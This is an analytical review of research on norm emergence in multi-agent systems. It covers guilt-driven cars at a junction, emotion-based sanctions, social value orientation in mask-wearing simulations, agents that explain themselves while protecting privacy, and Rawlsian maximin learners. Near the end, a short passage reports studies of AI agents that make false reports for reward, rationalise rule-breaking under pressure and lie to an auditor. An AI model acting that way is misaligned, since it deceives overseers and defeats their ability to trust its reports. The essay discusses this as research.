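Cha's larger numerical advantage is in travel time. Crossing the grid takes 19 ticks without delay. Cars averaged 19.98 ticks under Cha, which is 11.79% less than the 22.65 under an earlier framework and 18.55% less than the 24.53 under traffic signals that respond to arriving vehicles.

Mashayekhi, Du and colleagues (2016) designed the earlier framework, *Silk*, for societies whose members come and go. A central generator monitors the cars, imposes some hard constraints and recommends norms, which cars may accept or ignore. It also intervenes when outcomes become unfair. Silk can only handle fixed payoffs, so for the comparison Mashayekhi and colleagues set its payoff for stopping at zero. Cars in Silk therefore lost nothing by waiting, while cars in Cha lost more with every tick, which could account for part of the difference.

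The signals alternated between the two roads and stayed green as long as they detected vehicles. Signals at real junctions normally have a maximum green time, so a steady stream on one road can't hold up the other indefinitely. A version with such a limit would have been a harder test.

Neither comparison includes Cha without guilt, so the results do not show that guilt made the traffic faster. They are good evidence that cars can coordinate well by learning from one another, at least at a single simulated junction.

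### What guilty agents need to know

A car can only feel guilty about another's delay if it knows how long the other has waited. Mashayekhi and colleagues assume it has this information, which they say designers must either build in or have agents communicate. They leave false reports about experience out of scope, but reports of cost are just as open to abuse. If a car arrives with a cost of 0 but claims 6, it exceeds the threshold of 4, and another car with a cost of 0 will yield to it. If many cars did this, the threshold would no longer identify the cars that had actually waited. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) addresses the related problem of how agents can cooperate without observing one another's rewards.

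The guilt formula also compares two cars at a time, in keeping with the self-centred form of inequity aversion. If five cars are queuing behind the one that yields, letting another driver through delays six drivers by a tick, but the formula leaves out the five in the queue.

Mashayekhi and colleagues chose the guilt weight by hand. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to estimate it from human data. They used records of 40 people who chose between a safe payoff and a lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes also for a partner. Every few rounds, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Mehta and Shah defined guilt as the extra drop in a participant's happiness after a partner's bad result when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice. Their estimate was 1.118.

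Mehta and Shah then trained pairs of agents on a similar task and used this number as a penalty on risky choices that left the partner with less than the expected payoff. The agents chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, close to the human participants' rate of 48.4%. They chose it 39.8% of the time with a weight of 1, and 10.1% of the time without guilt. Guilt reduced the gap between the two agents' rewards from 2.55 to 1.55, but it also lowered their combined reward from 22.7 to 18.4.

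The match with human behaviour is less impressive than it looks. The estimate has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with strong guilt, no guilt or the opposite of guilt. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that it is not statistically significant ($p = 0.44$) and treat it as a starting assumption. The units also differ, because the regression measures points of happiness per bad outcome, whereas the agents multiply the estimate by a loss of payoff. In their tests, agents became more cautious as the weight rose, so some weight was bound to match the human rate. With such an uncertain estimate and one training run per setting, this weight could have matched by chance.

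### Emotions as sanctions

In Cha, guilt works against the established norm because it leads a car to give up its right of way. Tzeng and colleagues' Noe ties emotions to compliance. An agent that breaks a norm feels bad, and those who witness the violation feel negative emotions such as anger or disdain toward it. This guilt supports the existing norm whether or not that norm is fair.

Tzeng and colleagues tested Noe in a simulation with 400 agents and a grocery store that serves eight at a time. Each agent loses a unit of health per step and dies at zero, so it needs food. It can wait in the queue or jump it. The reward is 1 for keeping the norm with positive emotions, −1 for breaking it with negative emotions, and −500 for dying. An emotion fades after two steps, and the emotions an agent sees around it amplify the consequences it expects from each action. The comparison societies were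 one that always obeys the norm, one without sanctions, whose agents jump the queue when they cannot get food, and one with ordinary sanctions but no emotions.

| Society | Norm kept | Deaths | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | always | 55.3 | 8.95 |
| No sanctions | 22% | 81.6 | 5.45 |
| Sanctions only | 88% | 169.3 | 2.55 |
| Noe | 99% | 54.0 | 8.95 |

Noe's agents learned to queue within about 100 steps, compared with 1,500 in the society with only sanctions. Slow learners there took advantage of agents that had already learned to queue, many of which starved. The survivors had short waits and better average health (86 out of 100, against 79 in Noe), largely because so many others had died. Averages over survivors can make a harmful system look good, which is a reason to count the worst-off as well.

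Tzeng and colleagues conclude that emotions enforce norms better than sanctions alone. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of emotions, because Noe's agents also estimate the consequences of keeping or breaking the norm, while the agents in the sanctioning society do not. Anticipating the penalty of 500 for dying might account for much of the difference. Noe also performs almost the same as simple obedience, with about one fewer death and the same wait. Its agents could only stay in line or jump ahead, so they could not develop a norm of letting the hungriest go first, which might have prevented some deaths.

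As in Cha, agents are assumed to show what they feel and to read each other's emotions correctly. Tzeng and colleagues point out that people can also use emotions to influence or deceive, and that there is no agreed psychological model of emotion. Their later framework, Nest, adds messages and hints to the sanctions.

### Social value orientation

Guilt depends on a gap between two agents. Social value orientation, a concept from psychology, is a more general measure of how much one person cares about another's outcome. It takes the form of an angle $\theta$ on a circle, with one's own reward on the horizontal axis and other people's on the vertical. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2022), in *Fleur*, used it to calculate the reward from which an agent learns:

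$$\text{reward}_i = r_i\cos\theta + r_{-i}\sin\theta,$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own reward and $r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the agents it interacts with. An altruistic agent has an angle of 90° and counts only others' rewards. A prosocial agent, at 45°, gives both the same weight, and an individualistic one, at 0°, counts only its own. A competitive agent, at −45°, gains from its own reward and equally from others' losses.

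People vary more continuously. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), in which language-model agents are given an orientation in their instructions, lists the usual ranges: altruistic above 57.15°, prosocial down to 22.45°, individualistic down to −12.04°, and competitive below that. Fleur's altruist, who gives no weight to personal welfare, is an extreme case.

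Fleur's formula can conflict with inequity aversion. Suppose a prosocial agent can choose between 10 for itself with nothing for its partner, and 5 for each. Both options score 7.07, because at 45° only the total matters. An agent with Fehr and Schmidt's utility and a guilt weight above 0.5 would choose the equal split. In the psychologist Paul Van Lange's account, which Tzeng and colleagues cite, prosocial people want equality as well as a high joint outcome. Fleur's formula includes only the joint outcome. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) tries to fill this gap by combining altruistic and fairness preferences in learning agents.

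### Masks in a pandemic

In Fleur's simulation, the authorities have announced a mask rule. Agents meet in pairs, and each decides whether to wear a mask. In Tzeng and colleagues' example, Felix is infected, dislikes masks and shares a room with Elliot, who is healthy. Elliot gets 1 if Felix wears a mask and −1 if he does not. Felix's own health payoff is 0 either way. Acting on a personal preference is worth another 0.5. The table shows what each choice is worth to Felix under the four orientations, with the 0.5 added in full in the last column.

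| Felix's orientation | Mask | No mask | No mask, with his dislike of masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic (90°) | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| Prosocial (45°) | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.21 |
| Individualistic (0°) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Competitive (−45°) | −0.71 | 0.71 | 1.21 |

Felix dislikes wearing the mask but wears it if he is altruistic or prosocial. If he is individualistic, he leaves it off because he dislikes it, and if he is competitive, he would leave it off even if he didn't dislike it. Agents also react emotionally when someone keeps or breaks the norm, but these reactions are worth only 0.1, too little to outweigh a preference.

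If Felix is healthy and Elliot is infected, the mask protects Felix instead, so a prosocial or individualistic Felix has a reason to wear it. An altruistic Felix gives no weight to his own protection, so he follows his preference.

Tzeng and colleagues trained societies of 40 agents for 500,000 episodes and averaged their behaviour over another 100. Forty percent of the agents liked masks, forty percent disliked them and the rest were neutral. One society mixed the four orientations equally, and each of the others had only one.

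| Society | Compliance | Average payoff | Unmet preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 70.25% | 0.566 | 32.3% |
| Altruistic | 69.70% | 0.554 | 33.4% |
| Individualistic | 65.10% | 0.470 | 26.9% |
| Mixed | 63.40% | 0.448 | 29.6% |
| Competitive | 54.08% | 0.221 | 28.9% |

Compliance was 16 percentage points higher among prosocial agents than among competitive ones, but only five points higher than among individualistic ones. That five-point gain came with about five points more unmet preferences, which is roughly what one would expect if the extra compliance came from agents who would rather not have worn a mask. The trade may well be worth it in a pandemic, but the unmet preferences are still a drawback, as Tzeng and colleagues predicted.

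The mixed society did no better than the individualistic one, although half its members were altruistic or prosocial. Tzeng and colleagues suspect that the competitive quarter of its members was responsible. This fits Fehr and Schmidt's warning that a few members with other motives can cancel the effect of the rest.

The averages in the payoff column may not be on the same scale across the five societies. Tzeng and colleagues describe an agent's points as including its own reward, weighted by its orientation. If the averages use those points, an altruist's satisfaction at helping raises its society's score, and so does a competitor's satisfaction at harming. The compliance figures do not have this problem.

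Tzeng and colleagues describe their result as robust norm emergence, but every agent knew the mask norm from the start, and the simulation measured how many followed it. Compliance also never came near 90%, the usual threshold for emergence. The study is better evidence about compliance with a norm that protects other people than about emergence. Concern for others need not support a norm that harms them, so a prosocial driver at the junction might have good reason to ignore a right of way that kept someone else waiting. The study also reports neither the worst-off agent's outcome nor a measure of inequality, so it doesn't show whether prosocial societies are fairer.

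More concern for others does not always make coordination easier, either. With Cha's payoffs, an altruistic driver can never help the other car by going, so two altruists would both stop and wait. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) uses a game between pedestrians and vehicles to compare learners that optimise only the task reward with learners also rewarded for being predictable, aligning with values and recognising who has the advantage. The second group coordinated better, and its members had complementary orientations, as successful human pairs do. This suggests that the right amount of deference depends on one's role in the encounter.

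### Orientation combined with emotion

A fixed orientation also exposes generous agents to exploitation. In *Social Value Orientation and Integral Emotions in Multi-Agent Systems*, Collins, Houghton and Ajmeri (2023) let agents depart from their orientation in response to success and failure. Their agents play Colored Trails, a bargaining game in which two players need coloured chips to cross a board. One player proposes a chip exchange, and the other accepts or refuses. A player who uses three chips to reach the goal and has one left scores 10, while one who uses three chips but falls short scores 5.5.

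Each agent has an altruistic, cooperative or selfish orientation, and an emotional state between −1 and 1 that rises by 0.5 when it reaches the goal and falls by 0.5 when it does not. An agent at 0.5 has a 50% chance of setting its orientation aside and seeking an equal outcome, and an agent at 1 always does so. Negative states work the same way, except that the agent tries to get as far ahead of the other player as it can. The idea comes from research on wounded pride, in which people who had received poor offers later behaved spitefully, even towards strangers.

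Collins and colleagues simulated societies of 300 agents for 1,000 steps. In the society with all three orientations, the average scores were as follows.

| Agents | Fixed orientation | With emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 9.27 | 14.02 |
| Cooperative | 16.53 | 15.73 |
| Selfish | 21.79 | 17.24 |
| All | 15.86 | 15.66 |

The worst-off group gained about 50%, while the society as a whole lost very little. Inequality, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, fell from 0.324 to 0.085. The three societies with only two orientations also became more equal, though the average score fell by about 3% in two of them. Collins and colleagues had predicted that emotions would raise the average, but it did not rise significantly in any of the four societies.

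This is a much larger gain in fairness than Cha's, but its cause is uncertain. All the agents share the same two emotional strategies, so the more often they use them, the more alike the three groups become. Agents that switched strategies at random might also have become more equal, but the study did not test this. The printed formulas for choosing a proposal also do the opposite of what the text describes, since the one for seeking equality favours the largest gap. This may be a misprint, but if the program contained the same error, the results would need a different explanation. The agents have no norms, so the study addresses fairness between different kinds of agent but not which norms they would adopt.

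Collins (2025) returns to guilt in another form in *Human Influences on Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, which summarises work on "implicit responsibility". An agent with implicit responsibility penalises itself for failing to help another when it could have done so with little sacrifice or risk. In a simulation where agents forage to survive, those with this penalty learned to share resources in fewer trials than ordinary learners. Such an agent can decide when to help without an explicit norm or commitment, but programmers still have to write the conditions for responsibility separately for each environment. Collins plans to replace these conditions with a general measure of how far an agent can influence what happens next, and thinks the results so far need further testing.

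## Context, hints and reasons in norm enforcement, 2018 to 2024

An agent in Noe can see that bystanders are angry with it for jumping the queue, but it cannot tell them why it did. Between 2018 and 2024, some of the researchers who developed Elessar, Noe and Fleur designed agents that also exchange information, such as the reason for breaking a norm or a warning about what happens to those who break it. The researchers expected norms to spread faster and serve people better if agents could distinguish a reasonable exception from an ordinary violation.

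### Explaining why the phone rang

*Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2018) introduced Poros, whose agents decide whether a phone should ring or stay silent. Each agent acts for the person receiving the call, but its choice also affects the caller and anyone near the phone. Every place has a norm, such as answering calls at home and ignoring them in meetings, and so does every relationship. These norms can conflict, for example when someone in a meeting gets a call from their sick father.

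The others in the meeting can hear Alice's phone but do not know who is calling. A Poros agent tells them how the caller is related to Alice and whether the call is urgent, and it tells the caller where Alice is and who is with her. Each recipient works out what it would have done in that context and disapproves only if it would have acted differently. The norm against answering calls in meetings can therefore gain an exception for urgent calls.

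The agent uses linear regression on its past interactions to predict each action's payoffs to the people affected, then picks the action with the highest weighted sum of payoffs. Pragmatic agents weight everyone equally, considerate agents give more weight to neighbours, and selfish agents give most of the weight to their own user.

Ajmeri and colleagues simulated societies of 250 or 1,000 agents for 3,000 steps. They compared Poros with agents that follow a fixed list of norms and choose at random when two conflict, and with "sanctioning" agents that learn from approval and disapproval but share no context. They measured social experience, which is the combined payoff to the people affected by a call, and cohesion, which is the share of agents that regard an action as complying with the norms. The table gives the results for a densely connected society of 250 agents.

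| Society | Experience, sanctioning agents | Experience, Poros | Cohesion, sanctioning agents | Cohesion, Poros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 1.11 | 2.14 | 61.2% | 82.0% |
| Selfish | 1.22 | 2.13 | 63.5% | 82.0% |
| Considerate | −0.33 | −0.14 | 41.3% | 48.4% |

The fixed agents scored 0.53 in the pragmatic society, with a cohesion of 52.1%. Considerate agents did worst because they tried to spare the neighbours by silencing calls they should have answered.

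Much of Poros's advantage comes from how the researchers set the payoffs. Suppose Alice's father makes an urgent call during the meeting and there is one neighbour.

| Alice's phone | Alice | Caller | Neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent, no context | −0.50 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Rings, no context | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rings, neighbour accepts the context | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

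A neighbour who accepts the context gains 1 instead of losing 1, as if the phone had never rung. People do mind an interruption less when they know the reason, but the call still interrupts the meeting. Only societies that share context can earn this bonus, so the comparison does not show to what extent their agents made better decisions. Comparing the payoffs to callers and the people they called would have helped to separate the effect of better decisions from that of the bonus.

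The selfish society's scores are another reason for caution. They are almost the same as the pragmatic society's, even though the selfish society's agents tended to answer every call. Neither measure shows whether agents consider their neighbours when they decide.

### Norms as reasons

The norms a Poros agent follows are implicit in its regression, so the agent never formulates them. *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022) kept the phone scenario but had agents store norms as rules, such as "if the call is urgent, then ring". An agent can then give the rules behind its action as its reasons.

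Each agent begins without rules and creates some at random from features of the situations it meets. A genetic algorithm then makes new rules by swapping conditions between two of the fitter ones and sometimes adding or deleting a condition. A general rule can replace a narrower one if the general rule predicts rewards more accurately.

The reward for an action is a weighted sum of the payoffs $u_k$ to the people it affects:

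$$r = \sum_k w_k u_k.$$

Every rule behind the chosen action carries a predicted reward $p$, which the agent corrects after each call in the same way that Cha's cars correct their estimates, with a learning rate $\beta$ of 0.1. The rule also carries an average prediction error $\varepsilon$, which the agent updates similarly:

$$\varepsilon \leftarrow \varepsilon + \beta(|r-p| - \varepsilon).$$

The rule's fitness $F$ depends on its accuracy relative to the other rules that supported the action. Above a small tolerance, halving a rule's error multiplies its accuracy score by 32, so the algorithm strongly favours reliable rules. A rule that reliably predicts a bad outcome can still be fit, but its low prediction makes the agent less likely to act on it.

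The agent values each action by adding up the predicted rewards of the rules that support it, each multiplied by its fitness. Suppose Alice's agent has these rules when her father calls:

| Rule | Fitness | Predicted reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the call is urgent, ring | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 for ringing |
| If the caller is family, ring | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 for ringing |
| If in a meeting, ignore | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 for ignoring |

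Ringing wins by 1.3 to 0.9, and the agent sends the first two rules to Bob, who is in the same meeting. If Bob's agent has the first and third rules with the same numbers, but no rule about family, it counts only the reasons it shares, finds that ringing still wins by 1.0 to 0.9, and does not sanction Alice. Without the explanation, it would have considered only the rule about meetings.

This way of judging reasons favours people whose norms are common. If Alice answered because of a duty that nobody else's rules covered, her explanation would not stop others from sanctioning her like any other violator.

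Agrawal and colleagues ran each society eight times for 10,000 steps. Agents with a fixed list of norms scored about 0.68 for social experience and 27% for cohesion. The table compares agents that evolve rules but do not share them with agents that also give and evaluate reasons. In this study, selfish agents count only their own payoff, and considerate agents count only other agents' payoffs.

| Society | Experience without reasons | Experience with reasons | Cohesion without reasons | Cohesion with reasons |
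|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 1.21 | 1.94 | 55.7% | 88.8% |
| Considerate | 0.97 | 1.93 | 69.7% | 77.5% |
| Mixed | 1.12 | 1.76 | 57.6% | 77.7% |
| Selfish | 1.10 | 1.55 | 49.2% | 68.5% |

The payoffs again include a reward for accepted explanations. In the selfish society, the same two norms emerged with and without reasons, at identical adoption rates: ring for urgent calls (91.4%) and ignore casual calls from strangers (90.2%). Experience still rose by 0.45 when agents gave reasons, which Agrawal and colleagues attribute to neighbours accepting the explanations.

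In the pragmatic society, reasons did change the norms. Agents settled on a single norm, always to ring, instead of the six cautious rules that emerged without reasons, such as ringing for urgent calls, for family and in an emergency room. Under the single norm, the person called loses 1.50 whenever a stranger makes a casual call, but would have gained 1.50 if the phone had stayed silent.

Because a sum of payoffs can hide one person's losses in this way, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri built agents that consider the worst-off instead. Everyone in the simulation makes and receives calls, so the losses are spread around, but a person whom strangers called all day would bear far more of them.

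Even by total payoff, always ringing is a worse norm than one with an exception for strangers' casual calls. If neighbours accept whatever the norm prescribes, silence on such a call gives the person called 3.00 more and the caller 1.00 less, which raises the total by 2.00. The agents may have missed this exception because the general norm sustains itself: once neighbours expect every phone to ring, silence displeases them. In a meeting, silence then brings a total of $1.50 - 0.50 - 1.00 = 0$, and ringing brings $-1.50 + 0.50 + 1.00 = 0$, so a single agent gains nothing by trying the exception there. Giving reasons can therefore help a society agree on a norm without helping it find the best one.

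### Sanctions, messages and hints

Agents can also exchange information before any punishment. In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) distinguish three responses to Becka, who visits a café with COVID-19 symptoms. Alice sanctions her by reporting her to the authorities, who force her into quarantine. Charlie uses a direct message, or "tell", to warn her that people who go out with symptoms end up in quarantine. David gives her a hint by being cold towards her, and Becka has to infer what he means. Bystanders who notice any of these responses can also learn from them.

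Their framework, Nest, treats a message or hint as a sanction that might happen. It adds a shaping term to the reward in Q-learning:

$$F = \gamma\,\kappa\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a),$$

where $\Phi$ is the sanction associated with a state and action, and $\kappa$ is the probability that it will follow. Tzeng and colleagues set $\kappa$ at 0.5 for messages and 0.3 for hints. Suppose Becka is at home, where she expects no sanction, and considers going to the café, where the sanction is −1. With the discount factor $\gamma$ at 0.9, a message lowers the value of going by 0.45 and a hint lowers it by 0.27.

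The simulation has 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start. At each step, every agent chooses between home, a park, a café and a vaccination clinic. A norm prohibits infected agents from entering the three public places. Agents gain 1 for meeting a goal such as shopping, lose 1 for missing it, lose 1 when forced into quarantine and lose 2 if they die. Vaccination halves the chance of catching the disease.

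Tzeng and colleagues gave each communicating society the same 38% chance of a response, to keep the amount of information equal. In one society, every response was a sanction. In the others, there was a 20% chance of a sanction and an 18% chance of an expressed emotion, message or hint. The figures are averages over 20 runs.

| Society | Died | Vaccinated | Infected agents who stayed home | Goal satisfaction |
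|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 41.0% | 82.4% | 61% | 0.19 |
| Sanctions only | 19.8% | 36.7% | 96% | 0.26 |
| Sanctions and emotions | 29.1% | 32.7% | 95% | 0.23 |
| Sanctions and messages | 20.8% | 35.3% | 95% | 0.26 |
| Nest (sanctions and hints) | 2.1% | 93.6% | 99% | 0.31 |

Nest did best on every measure, and its agents also learned to isolate themselves fastest. The messages did less well. Replacing nearly half the sanctions with messages left deaths and goal satisfaction about the same, though that is still useful if messages are kinder than forced quarantine. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) says both tells and hints enforce norms faster than pure sanctions, but Tzeng and colleagues report faster emergence only for the societies with hints or emotions.

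Hints about isolation cannot fully explain why so few agents died in Nest, because its infected agents stayed home only slightly more often than those in the other communicating societies. The societies differed much more in vaccination, which the hints did not mention. Tzeng and colleagues say that Nest's agents learned that vaccination maximised their payoff, but this does not explain why agents in the other communicating societies failed to learn it. Stronger signals may have scared them away from the clinic, which is one of the places closed to the infected. Observers mistake a healthy agent for a sick one 20% of the time, so even a healthy agent runs a risk by going there. The study did not test this explanation.

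The study also did not test hints by themselves. Nest's agents feel guilt or pleasure about their own conduct, as agents in the emotional society do, but the agents that receive messages have no such feelings. A society with both messages and guilt would have shown whether the hints were responsible.

As in Fleur, the norm was in place from the start, so the high rates of isolation partly measure compliance. Vaccination is a clearer case of emergence, since nobody had prescribed it and more than 90% of Nest's agents adopted it. But the results are averages and omit how often healthy agents received hints or went into quarantine by mistake. Such effective enforcement might harm people with a chronic cough, who could be mistaken for infected.

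### How much to reveal

Explanations can reveal private information, a drawback that the phone experiments left out. Poros is meant to enhance privacy, which Ajmeri and colleagues understand partly as freedom from intrusion, but its agents always reveal the full context. For example, Alice's agent excuses her ringing phone by telling everyone in a meeting that her father is ill. In 2023, Tzeng warned in *Understanding the Interplay of Social Signals and Values in Norm Emergence* that explanations that ignore individual differences can leak private information or overload the people who receive them.

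Giving rules instead of the full context helps a little. Agrawal and colleagues compared agents that gave rules with Poros agents, which gave the full context. Social experience and cohesion were similar, but the agents that gave rules withheld 19.7% of the situation's features. They also chose an action about 50 times faster, because they did not have to search a growing history.

*Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) went further with Exanna, whose agents choose what to reveal. In the paper's example, Bella doesn't wear a mask at the office because there is no risk of infection and masks give her eczema. If she and her colleague Alice both care about health, the first reason is enough, and Bella can keep her skin condition private.

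An Exanna agent first learns if-then rules much as Agrawal and colleagues' agents do. It values an action at $\sum_i v_i r_i$, where $r_i$ is the payoff for each value and $v_i$ is that value's importance, with further payoffs for the place and other agents' reactions. For example, an agent that weights health at 0.7 and freedom at 0.3 may dislike masks but face a high risk of infection. Wearing one is worth $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$, and going without is worth −0.4. When the agent explains its choice, it leaves out any private facts in its rules that relate neither to its own values nor to the observer's. The observer adds what remains to its beliefs, works out what it would have done, and accepts the explanation if that matches the agent's choice.

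The simulation had 200 agents who met at homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital. Half valued only health, and half valued only the freedom to follow their own preference about masks. In the comparison societies, agents shared either everything or their complete decision rules. The results come from ten runs of 30,000 steps.

| Society | Explanations accepted | Social experience (−3 to 3) | Private facts withheld | Departure from own goal |
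|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 58% | 0.59 | 0% | 0.10 |
| Share rules | 58% | 0.62 | almost 0% | 0.09 |
| Exanna | 60% | 0.70 | 25% | 0.12 |

The gain in acceptance was only two percentage points, but Tzeng and colleagues call it large because it is large relative to the variation between runs. In a second experiment, in which every agent gave some weight to both values, Exanna's advantage over sharing everything was not statistically significant on this measure. Social experience improved in both experiments.

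The privacy figure follows almost directly from the deletion rule. In this scenario, an agent's private facts are its belief about the risk of infection, which relates to health, and its preference about masks, which relates to freedom. Two agents that value only health can leave out the preference, and two that value only freedom can leave out the belief about risk. Such pairs make up about half of all meetings, and each withholds half of its private facts, which gives the figure of 25%.

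When an agent that values health meets one that values freedom, both facts are relevant and neither stays private. Exanna therefore protects people's privacy only from those who share their values, and they have to disclose everything to anyone else. The agents can also see one another's values from the start, although values may be more sensitive than a preference about masks. The agents receive no penalty for losing privacy, so they cannot learn when keeping a secret is worth a conflict. Tzeng and colleagues list such a penalty among the things to add in future.

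The study does report results for each type of agent, which helps to show whether the improvement left either type worse off. Agents that valued freedom gave up slightly more of their goals, and their payoff for their own actions fell from 0.96 to 0.94, but their payoff as observers rose from about −0.37 to −0.28. Agents that valued health kept the same payoff as actors and gained as observers. Neither type appears to have lost overall, but each result is an average over half the society and gives little information about the worst-off member.

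Every norm that emerged in the three societies required a mask. One of them covered Bella's situation, in which there is no risk and an agent who dislikes masks is at the office with a colleague who values health. The explanations may have won some acceptance for individual exceptions, but they did not produce a norm that allowed Bella's exception.

Research on both sides of this trade-off continues. *Papers Accepted for Presentation*, the 2026 list from the COIN workshop series on norms and governance in multi-agent systems, includes a paper by Woodgate, Collins and colleagues on explainability and one by Aydın, Demir and Yolum on learning to respect privacy when shared content concerns several people.

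### When agents do not tell the truth

None of the four systems includes agents that lie. If Alice's agent described every call as urgent, her neighbours could not check, and whenever they accepted the excuse they would approve of the call instead of disapproving. Ajmeri and colleagues mention white lies, such as a father saying that his son is in hospital rather than in drug rehabilitation. Such a lie protects privacy and may avoid conflict, but the listeners learn something false about when people break the norm.

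Even honest reactions can mislead. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes the objection that many sanctions among people result from mistakes, delayed reactions or revenge, so a newcomer cannot safely infer a norm from them. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) considers agents built on language models that can report one another for breaking norms. In the simplest version, any reported agent is removed and receives no further reward. Because the agents compete for a limited total reward, an agent could gain by making a false report. The paper then explores more robust mechanisms.

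Agrawal and colleagues' agents give the rules that produced their action, so their reasons are accurate by construction, but a language model writes its explanation as text, which need not match how it reached the decision. According to *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), agents under pressure to finish a task shift from citing rules to rationalising what they have done. Their explanations remain fluent but reveal less about the real criteria for their decisions. *Follow the Norm* (2026) gives the example of a system that uses a learned norm of loyalty to justify lying to an auditor.

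In *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents instead test their reasons before they act. They may break a traffic rule, for instance to escape a fire, only if they judge that doing so is necessary and proportionate and that no lawful alternative would work. Each agent stores its justification in its own memory, and nearby agents see only what it does, so no other agent can challenge the justification.

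## Learning agents guided by Rawls's maximin principle, 2025

Agents that learn norms from what others do can learn bad norms as readily as good ones. A car new to the junction that watched a thousand crossings would conclude that east-west traffic ought to wait, however long those drivers had already waited. Woodgate and colleagues consider this inference mistaken, because what a society does doesn't show what it ought to do. In 2025 they published RAWL·E, a design for learning agents that earn extra reward when they improve the position of the worst-off. RAWL·E agents therefore use maximin as they learn, whereas Mashayekhi and colleagues had used it only to judge their cars' results.

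### From what is to what ought to be

The philosopher David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that facts alone cannot entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Getting from "most drivers let north-south traffic go first" to "drivers ought to let north-south traffic go first" requires a further premise, such as "drivers ought to do what most drivers do". *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) applies this point to machines that imitate people, and calls the error the naturalistic fallacy, as philosophers have since G. E. Moore.

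*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) rejects the general premise that machines ought to reflect the values people display, because people regularly behave in ways that no machine should copy. Developers could remove the bad examples from the data, but the machine's norms would then depend on the principles they used to tell good examples from bad, and they would have to justify those principles.

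Collecting more data does not help either. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), records of behaviour show what people chose but are compatible with different views of what they ought to have chosen. A driver who lets another car through may think it right, fear the other driver's anger or simply be in no hurry. Recording more crossings would not settle whether yielding was right.

Woodgate and colleagues direct the argument at several of the systems described above. It applies well to Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learners, which adopted pointless rules merely because they believed the rules existed. It applies less well to Fleur, which Woodgate and colleagues class with methods that appeal to preferences, because Fleur's designers assigned each agent's concern for others rather than inferring it from a society's behavior.

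To avoid the problem, they turn to normative ethics, the branch of philosophy that studies which actions are right and why. Its principles are prescriptive from the start, and philosophers defend them with reasons that do not depend on what a particular society does.

### Whether choosing maximin solves the problem

The reasoning is valid if maximin is a premise. Agents ought to improve the position of the worst-off, and giving away this berry would do that, so the agent ought to give it away. An argument from preferences is also valid if it adds the premise that agents ought to satisfy people's preferences. Both approaches then rely on a normative premise, and choosing between them depends on which premise is easier to defend.

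Woodgate and colleagues defend their choice of maximin only briefly. They call it "a widely respected fairness principle", which is a fact about what people think, and otherwise rely on philosophers' reasons for it. *The Specification Trap* considers a comparable step, in which designers assume that a person has a utility function and let the machine estimate it, and concludes that this "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it". RAWL·E moves the problem to the designer in much the same way. The designer picks the principle and decides what counts as well-being, whose well-being counts, and how much it counts against an agent's own reward. Rawls's theory does not settle any of these choices for a society of berry-picking agents.

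Writing a principle down still has an advantage, because other people can inspect and dispute it. This is harder with norms absorbed from a mass of behaviour. Woodgate (2025) argues in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* that a decision based on a principle can be explained by the reasons that justify the principle. Woodgate also concedes that a system with a single moral doctrine may impose it on people who reject it, and that every principle has some counter-intuitive implications. Woodgate and Ajmeri have since combined several principles in one agent, PriENE.

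### What Rawls meant the principle for

Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their position in it or even their talents. He argued that they would accept inequalities only if these benefited the least advantaged, a rule he called the difference principle. The rule applies to the "basic structure" of society, meaning its constitution and main economic and social arrangements.

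In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) argued that people behind this veil of ignorance would choose differently. Suppose someone in New York can keep a dull, badly paid job or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The worst outcome of flying is death in a crash, so a person who considers only worst outcomes must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi held that rational people weigh outcomes by their probability, and that people choosing a society this way would maximise average utility.

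In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) replied in part that a maximin criterion for fair distribution and a maximin rule for choice under uncertainty "are two very different things". He also gave reasons for the criterion that do not depend on the rule. If those reasons are good, the Chicago example does not refute the criterion.

In another of Harsanyi's examples, which concerns distribution directly, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle favours the cancer patient, who is worse off, but Harsanyi thought utilitarian ethics and common sense both favour the patient who would benefit more. He objected most to the absolute priority the principle gives the worst-off person, whose slightest interest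 outweighs the greatest interests of everyone else.

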